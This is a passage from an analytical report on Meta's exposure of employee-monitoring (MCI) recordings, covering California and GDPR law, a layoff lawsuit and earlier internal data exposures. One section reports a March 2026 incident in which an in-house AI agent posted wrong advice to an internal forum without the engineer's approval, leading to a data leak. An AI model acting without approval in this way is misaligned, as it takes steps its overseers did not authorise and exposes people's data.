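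Employees would have better evidence that the security was unreasonable, because Bosworth admitted that MCI fell short of its own privacy review. A company can miss its own standard and still meet the legal one, but the admission would be awkward for Meta as a defendant.

Statutory damages run from $100 to $750 per person per incident, before adjustments for inflation, and a person who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead. If a hypothetical 10,000 Californians qualified, Meta would owe between $1 million and $7.5 million, the higher of which is about what it planned to spend on AI every half hour in 2026.

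Before suing for statutory damages, a person must give the business 30 days' written notice. If the business cures the violation in that time and confirms this in writing, the person can't claim those damages. But improving security after a breach doesn't count as a cure, so restricting access to the tables in June would not have given Meta this defense.

### The rights to know, delete and limit

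Employees also have privacy rights that don't depend on the exposure. California's privacy act originally exempted much of the information employers hold about staff. That exemption ended on 1 January 2023, and the act now treats employees and independent contractors as "consumers", according to Seyfarth's employment-law guide *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023).

Section 1798.100, reproduced in Greenberg Traurig's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, requires a business to tell people, at or before collection, which categories of information it will collect and why. The business can't add categories without a new notice. If the employee was right that MCI was also recording clipboard contents and web addresses, Meta needed to have listed them in a notice. The April announcement apparently didn't list them, but Meta may have covered them in a general privacy notice for its staff, which no outlet has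 described.

Employees can ask their employer to show them, correct or delete the information it holds about them. Fisher Phillips' *California Employers Beware* notes exceptions to deletion, for instance when an employer has to keep records to comply with the law. Meta had said that it could not delete one person's "dissociated" MCI records. That would be a good reason to refuse deletion only if Meta could not link the stored records to individuals. The company's general description doesn't establish this, and the reason is weak for chats that contain names.

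The right to limit lets people restrict a business's use of their sensitive information to what an average consumer would reasonably expect, according to Justia's *2022 California Code* (2022). The act's definition of sensitive information includes the contents of messages unless the business is their intended recipient. Few people who write to a colleague about an operation expect the message to be used to train an AI model. But the act exempts sensitive information that a business collects for purposes other than inferring characteristics about a person, and Meta would probably say it only wanted to learn how people use computers. Whether that is true depends on what Meta did with the recordings, and those details are unpublished.

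Employees would depend largely on California's regulators to enforce these rights, because section 1798.150 doesn't let them sue over violations of the act's other sections.

### The EU's broader definition

Article 4(12) of the GDPR defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful loss, destruction or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure of it or access to it. "Personal data" means any information about an identifiable person, so the performance review and the complaint about a manager both count.

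Ireland's Data Protection Commission applied this definition to Meta in 2024, when it fined the company for keeping readable user passwords on internal systems. The Data Protection Commission (2024) reasoned in its summary of the decision that unauthorized disclosure can happen within a company, without an outside attack. It relied on the fact that employees *could* open the passwords. The law firm Matheson's *DPC adopts broad interpretation of definition of personal data breach* concludes more generally that a security failure combined with potential access by unauthorized employees may be enough for a breach.

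The MCI exposure fits this reasoning closely. The regulator found a breach of security partly because Meta's own policy had banned readable passwords, and Bosworth's admission about the privacy review could support a similar finding here. Clayton's statement that Meta had no indication of improper access would not be a defense to a charge that a breach occurred, though it might help show that the harm was small. The precedent has limits, since a regulator's decision doesn't bind every court, and Matheson itself called the interpretation broad.

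Article 33 requires a company to report a breach to the regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The Data Protection Commission applied this rule to the passwords too in its *Inquiry into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*. If Meta became aware of the MCI breach on Thursday 18 June, the 72 hours ended on Sunday 21 June, a day before most employees heard about it. A company doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people at risk, but that would be hard to argue about private conversations that the whole company could open. No outlet has established whether Meta reported the breach.

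Article 34 also requires the company to tell the people affected when the risk to them is high. In August 2026 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined the country's health service €15,000 for failing to do so after intruders got into paper records in disused hospitals, and €30,000 for missing the 72-hour deadline (Data Protection Commission, 2026).

### Whether the GDPR reaches MCI

Meta installed the tool only on American computers, so the GDPR's definition of a breach matters only if the regulation applies to the recordings. Meta has acknowledged that the tool captured messages from colleagues abroad, which connects the recordings to the regulation. The Next Web's *Meta's employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) adds that the tool would also capture emails between an American account manager and a European customer.

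The GDPR can apply in two ways. It covers processing connected with the activities of a company's European establishment, wherever the computers are. The colleague in Dublin works for Meta's Irish operation, and if that operation was responsible for the chat before an American team copied it, the recording might fall under the regulation. The GDPR also covers companies outside the EU that monitor the behavior of people inside it. Allwork.Space reported that Sardeli, the NOYB lawyer, told Reuters a key question was whether the collection of European data was "incidental" or counted as monitoring.

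Meta's best argument is that it was monitoring the employee in California and captured the Dublin colleague's words only because they were on the screen. According to The Next Web, NOYB's position is that nothing this routine can be incidental. NOYB seems to be right about the ordinary meaning of "incidental", because an American who works with a Dublin team will have its messages on the screen every day. But "monitoring" suggests following what a person does, and that description only loosely fits a tool that records the Dublin colleague only when an American opens the chat. The first route therefore looks more promising for a complaint.

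That route depends on which Meta company controlled the chats and the recordings, which is not in the reports. Someone would also have to show that European messages were in the exposed tables and not just in the original recordings. Some almost certainly were, given two months of chats at a company with large European offices.

### No inquiry found

There is no public sign that any regulator has opened an inquiry into MCI or the exposure. The Next Web reported on 1 June, three weeks before the pause, that the Irish commission had not opened a formal investigation. The commission's announcements from the following months, up to mid-November, include decisions about hospitals and the dating service Tinder but nothing about the tracking program.

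This is weak evidence that the commission has lost interest. It opened the Tinder inquiry in January 2020 and announced the result in November 2026, so an inquiry into MCI is very unlikely to have produced a decision by now. The commission could also be asking Meta questions informally. It evidently did so before June, when Meta told it what the tool was for.

Coverage of the exposure mentions no action by California's attorney general or its privacy agency either, though an early-stage inquiry might not be public. The attorney general has looked into the subject before, in the investigative sweep of employers that prompted Fisher Phillips' advice.

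### The July lawsuit over the layoffs

Twenty-six anonymous current and former employees sued Meta in federal court in Northern California in July over its May layoffs, not the exposure. They allege that Meta used AI to choose whom to lay off and disproportionately picked people who had taken medical or family leave or had disabilities.

The plaintiffs filed on Monday 13 July, according to Black (2026) in *Wave of the Future*, for Law.com, and Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit challenges Meta's use of artificial intelligence to make layoff decisions*. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026), dated 15 July, says "yesterday", which would be the 14th. Ortutay and Olson (2026) report in the Associated Press story *26 Meta employees accuse Mark Zuckerberg of using AI to target 8,000* that the plaintiffs filed late on Monday, which probably explains the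 discrepancy.

The complaint describes a "constellation" of systems that scored and ranked employees, including keystroke and activity monitoring and dashboards of how much each person used AI tools. The plaintiffs argue that people on leave could not generate such data and that Meta did not adjust for this. Suppose two engineers each make ten code changes a week, and Meta counts the changes over 26 weeks. The engineer who works throughout has 260, and the one who takes 12 weeks of leave has 140. Dividing by the weeks each person worked would show that they were equally productive.

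If Meta used MCI recordings this way, it broke its April promise not to use them to assess performance. The timing makes that use a little doubtful, because Meta announced MCI on 21 April and began notifying people of layoffs on 20 May, leaving about four weeks of recordings. However, the plaintiffs allege that the monitoring program was running before Meta announced it under that name, according to HCAMag's *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave*. The monitoring data in the complaint could also have come from Meta's older security tools.

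The complaint mentions the June exposure as part of the program's history, but the reported claims concern discrimination and protected leave, and none seeks damages because coworkers could read private chats. The complaint also alleges that the program sometimes captured voice and video. If so, the "transcriptions" in the incident documents may have been of speech, but the allegation is unproven.

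The plaintiffs also complain about how Meta introduced the program. HR Grapevine's *‘Penalized’* (2026) quotes them as saying an engineer announced it in a secondary group, with "no consent or click-through acknowledgment". Entrepreneur, however, had described a pop-up asking each person to enable the tool. The Next Web's *Meta sued by 26 employees who say its AI systems targeted workers* (2026) gives a narrower version of the complaint's claim, that at least some teams got no consent prompt. That version would reconcile the two accounts.

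Meta replied that the claims "lack merit and are not based on facts" and that such decisions "were and are made by people, not AI". The second statement could be true even if managers chose whom to lay off from a list ranked by software.

The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs appears not to be a class action, although Daily Journal's *Meta sued over alleged AI-driven layoffs targeting protected workers* calls it a proposed one. HR Grapevine reports that Meta's staff sign an arbitration agreement that bars class actions, so each plaintiff must take an individual claim to a private arbitrator. The plaintiffs asked the court only to stop the layoffs in the meantime and to order an independent audit of the selection process.

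Judge William Orrick refused an emergency order on 17 July, finding that the plaintiffs had not shown "irreparable harm", meaning harm that money can't repair, according to MLex's *US judge denies temporary restraining order for laid off Meta employees* (2026). Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts* reported that he had said at a hearing he would look more closely at four plaintiffs on work visas. The ruling let Meta proceed with the layoffs from 22 July, though the plaintiffs' lawyers stressed that he had also seen "serious questions" about Meta's conduct, according to Carrier Management (2026). Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* notes that he could still grant a longer-lasting injunction if further evidence about how employees were selected supported one.

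By 24 August that looked unlikely. *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration* (Miller, 2026) reports that Orrick said the record did not persuade him that the plaintiffs would probably win. He also said their claims seemed better suited to arbitration, where they could still ask for the audit. No later ruling has turned up, and no court has decided whether the allegations are true.

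If the arbitration agreement covers privacy claims, as broad employment agreements often do, an employee seeking a few hundred dollars under section 1798.150 would have to bring the claim alone, in private arbitration. A job applicant or relative whose email ended up in the tables would not have signed the agreement, but would have to find out the email was there before suing.

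## Two earlier internal exposures at Meta

Employees who petitioned against MCI in May cited two earlier cases in which Meta had left sensitive data open to its own staff. Meta admitted in 2019 that it had stored some users' passwords in readable form for years. In March 2026, an engineer followed an AI agent's bad advice and exposed company and user data to colleagues.

### How readable passwords got into the logs

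A website can check a password without keeping it. When someone creates an account, the site converts the password into a string of characters called a hash, which is practically impossible to reverse, and stores only the hash. At the next login, it hashes whatever the person types and compares the result with the stored hash. In *Keeping Passwords Secure*, Meta's public statement on the incident, Canahuati (2019) wrote that the company's login systems protect passwords this way.

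The readable passwords were in Meta's logs, the records that programs keep to help engineers find faults. Meta had software that blanked out passwords before they reached a log, but it did not cover the servers of Facebook Lite, a version of the app for slow connections, because those servers were not supposed to log anything sensitive. The servers began logging passwords after code changes in November and December 2018, according to the full decision by Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2024).

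On 7 January 2019, a security engineer searching error logs for passwords found a small set of them. Meta planned to tell the affected users on 1 February, but the day before, the same engineer found a much larger set. The company postponed the notices and spent the next month searching its systems with an upgraded detection tool, then checking the results by hand. It found unlabelled passwords inside longer strings of data.

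By comparison, Meta's first attempt to repair the MCI tables in June 2026 took four hours and failed, although in that case the engineers knew which program the data came from.

### How many accounts, and for how long

Canahuati estimated that the exposure affected hundreds of millions of Facebook Lite users and tens of millions of other Facebook users. The first estimate for Instagram was tens of thousands of users, but the company raised it to millions four weeks later. A senior employee, speaking anonymously, told the security journalist Brian Krebs, who broke the story on KrebsOnSecurity (2019), that the total was between 200 million and 600 million. The Irish commission put the number of affected EU users in the tens of millions and blacked out the exact figure in its published decision.

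Krebs's source said investigators had found archives of readable passwords dating back to 2012, so the problem had existed in some form for about seven years. The commission examined only the two faults from late 2018. These lasted three months at most, because Meta found both by the end of January 2019, but they accounted for about 85% of the EU passwords involved.

Meta told the commission that it automatically deleted most of the logged data after 30 or 90 days, and estimated that 98% of the Facebook Lite passwords were in data sets it kept for 90 days or less.

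### Who could search the passwords, and who ran queries

More than 20,000 employees could search the passwords, according to Krebs's source. Meta conceded to the commission that this was possible for at least some of the data. It said in May 2019 that most of the data sets had restricted access, but by the figures it supplied in August, only 52 of about 109 tables containing passwords were limited to certain teams or employees, and 57 had no such limits.

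Meta added that company policy allowed employees to open those 57 tables only for a legitimate business reason. The policy alone could not stop employees from querying the tables, though, and at least one employee had opened 54 of them.

Krebs's source said access logs showed that some 2,000 engineers or developers had made about nine million queries for data that contained readable passwords. Meta said it was misleading to suggest that these queries had returned passwords, because the tables held large amounts of unrelated data. Its investigators manually reviewed the queries that could have returned any kind of user data, about 118,000 made by around 3,850 employees. They found no evidence of abuse, and found that only the security team's queries had specifically targeted passwords.

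Filtering explains why Meta's count of queries was so much lower, but it should also have reduced the number of people, which instead nearly doubled. The source may have seen an interim count from before Meta had found all the tables. I trust Meta's figures more because they came later and the company gave them to a regulator.

The review was incomplete because Meta lacked logs for 3.6% of the data sources, and the logs it had went back only to 2014, while the oldest archives dated from 2012. The review looked for queries aimed at passwords, so it would also miss an engineer who ran an ordinary query, noticed a password in the results and wrote it down.

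Still, these figures are far more informative than anything Meta has published about MCI. They also show that Meta's usual wording rules out very little. In March 2019 Canahuati wrote that Meta had "found no evidence to date that anyone internally abused or improperly accessed" the passwords. According to the later figures, that statement was compatible with thousands of employees having pulled user data from the tables. Clayton used almost identical wording about MCI in June 2026.

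### The €91 million fine

By 10 January 2019, three days after the first discovery, Meta had concluded that the small set of passwords was not a personal data breach, and it took the same view of the larger set. The company told the Irish commission about the passwords on 21 March, the day after it learned that Krebs was preparing a story. It said it had already planned to notify users on 22 March, but it did so in April. Meta did not make users change their passwords. Scott Renfro, a Facebook software engineer, told Krebs that the company wanted to force password changes only where there were definite signs of abuse.

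Meta defended its view of the incident by arguing that data being accessible is different from someone accessing it, and that disclosure requires a recipient who knows what they have received. It also said that only employees with a duty of confidentiality could have seen the passwords.

The commission rejected all of these arguments. It reasoned that "access to" something can mean the opportunity to obtain it, and that a person can receive data without realizing what it is. Employees' general duty of confidentiality made no difference, because nobody on Meta's staff had permission to see users' unencrypted passwords.

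On 26 September 2024 the Data Protection Commission reprimanded Meta and fined it €91 million: €75 million for inadequate security, €8 million for failing to report the larger incident in time and €8 million for failing to document the breaches. Meta's decision not to treat the incidents as breaches led to the last two fines, which total €16 million.

### The AI agent's advice in March 2026

In March 2026 a Meta employee asked a technical question on an internal forum. A software engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyze the question, and the agent posted its answer in the forum without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which had seen an internal incident report. The answer was wrong, and an employee who followed it made a large amount of company and user data available to engineers who had no permission to see it.

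*Meta AI agent's instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, The Guardian, 2026) reported that the exposure lasted two hours. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) says that it lasted almost two hours and that Meta graded it SEV 1, the company's second-highest level. According to OODA Loop's *Meta is having trouble with rogue AI agents*, the employee who followed the advice was the one who had asked the question.

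None of these accounts describes the question or the advice, but an invented example shows how a helpful answer could expose data. An employee asks why a nightly job keeps failing with a permissions error. The agent suggests giving the job's group access to the folder it is trying to read. The employee does this and the job runs. But the group also includes 3,000 engineers, who can now read the tables of user data in that folder.

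Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist, told Down that an engineer who has worked somewhere for two years knows which systems affect customers, whereas an agent lacks that knowledge unless someone puts it in the prompt. This may well explain the bad advice, but not why the employee, who could have had that knowledge, acted on it.

Clayton told The Verge that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question", and that the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the answer had done further checks. He also said the employee knew from a disclaimer in the footer that the answer came from a bot.

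This is a fair correction to headlines about a "rogue" agent, which might suggest that it had changed the permissions itself. But Clayton's defense leaves out that the agent did something nobody had approved when it posted the answer. The defense also relies heavily on one engineer's caution. People make mistakes whether the advice comes from a bot or a colleague, so a company holding sensitive data needs a way to stop a single bad change from exposing it.

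Meta said that "no user data was mishandled". The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* adds that the company had no evidence of anyone exploiting the access. Meta may have had good grounds for saying this, since two hours of logs are much easier to check than several years of them, but it did not publish any counts.

### The three exposures compared

| | Passwords (found January 2019) | AI agent's advice (March 2026) | MCI data (June 2026) |
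|---|---|---|---|
| Whose data | Facebook and Instagram users | Users and the company | US employees and people who wrote to them |
| What kind | Readable passwords | "Sensitive" data, not described further | Private conversations, prompts, transcriptions, performance data |
| Cause | Software faults that logged passwords | An employee followed wrong advice | A researcher put processed data in the wrong place, according to Bosworth |
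| Who could see it | More than 20,000 staff, for some tables | Engineers, number unknown | Everyone at the company, roughly 70,000 people |
| How long | Up to three months for most, years for some | About two hours | Unknown |
| Known access | About 3,850 staff ran queries that returned user data; Meta found no abuse | No counts; Meta said no user data was mishandled | No counts; Meta had "no indication" of improper access |
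| How it became public | An anonymous employee told a journalist | The press obtained an incident report | The press obtained internal notices and screenshots |
| What followed | Notices to users, a reprimand and a €91 million fine | No reported penalty | Meta paused the program |

In all three cases, staff could read sensitive data they did not need for their work, and the public learned of it from the press before Meta announced anything.

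The causes have less in common. In 2019 the open tables had suitable permissions for what Meta thought they contained, but passwords had got into them by mistake. Meta knew that the MCI recordings were sensitive and had promised staff tight control over them. Failing to protect data that a company deliberately collected is harder to excuse than overlooking passwords it didn't know it had.

The remedies differ for the same reason. Nobody needs passwords in an error log, so Meta could remove them by extending its filter to the Facebook Lite servers. Filtering the MCI data the same way would have removed much of what made it useful, because researchers wanted to know what people were doing on their screens. Meta therefore depended much more on access controls to protect the MCI data.

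The harm to the people affected would also differ. A stolen password can give a stranger control of an account, but the owner can change it. Employees have no similar remedy once a manager has read their conversations.

Rollet and Dixit (2026) reported in *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* that Meta graded the June incident SEV 2. The March incident received a more serious grade. Meta has not explained either grade, but the length of the exposures is unlikely to be the reason for the difference, since the March one lasted only two hours. Meta may treat the exposure of user data as more serious than the exposure of employee data, or the data exposed in March may have been more damaging.

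### What three cases can show about Meta's controls

Rollet and Dixit called the June exposure the latest in "a string of recent security incidents". Their list includes the takeover of Instagram accounts through Meta's AI chatbot. Outsiders carried out that attack, so it has little bearing on whether Meta can keep data away from its own staff.

Three cases over seven years can't show how often Meta's internal controls fail. The petitioners chose their two examples because they were failures, leaving out projects that kept their data secure, and other exposures may never have reached the press. The cases also don't show that Meta is worse than similar companies. Krebs noted that GitHub and Twitter had recently admitted to storing readable passwords too, although fewer of their employees could see them, and for much shorter periods.

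The Data Protection Commission found a "serious and systemic failure" in 2019, but in its summary the phrase describes the missing filter on the Facebook Lite servers, not all of Meta's controls.

Meta says it has changed a great deal since then. Its *Privacy Progress Update* reports that the company has invested more than $8 billion in its privacy program since 2019 and that over 3,000 people work primarily on privacy. Each month, they review an average of 1,400 products, features and data practices before launch. A "privacy red team" tests the company's defenses by acting as people, including insiders, who are trying to get around them.

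Meta reviews about 16,800 projects a year, so even a very reliable process would sometimes fail. If one in 10,000 projects led to an exposure like these (an invented rate), there would be one or two exposures a year, roughly the number the press reported in the first half of 2026. A low average failure rate is not enough for a project that records most of the company's American staff. Someone at Meta could reasonably consider one or two exposures a year a good record, but that would be little comfort to an employee whose messages were in the tables.

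The amount of money and the number of reviews are also weak evidence that the reviews work. Meta says the process includes a technical check meant to ensure that "what was agreed upon in Privacy Review is actually implemented". Bosworth admitted that MCI's implementation had fallen short of its review, which is the kind of failure this check is supposed to catch.

Meta may not have run the check on MCI, since much of its account concerns products and user data. The check may also have missed the fault, or MCI may have passed in April before the researcher made the exposed copy. The last seems most likely to me, because it fits Bosworth's account of data going astray "downstream". If so, more thorough reviews before launch would not have helped much. Meta would have needed to keep checking where the data went for as long as researchers were using it.
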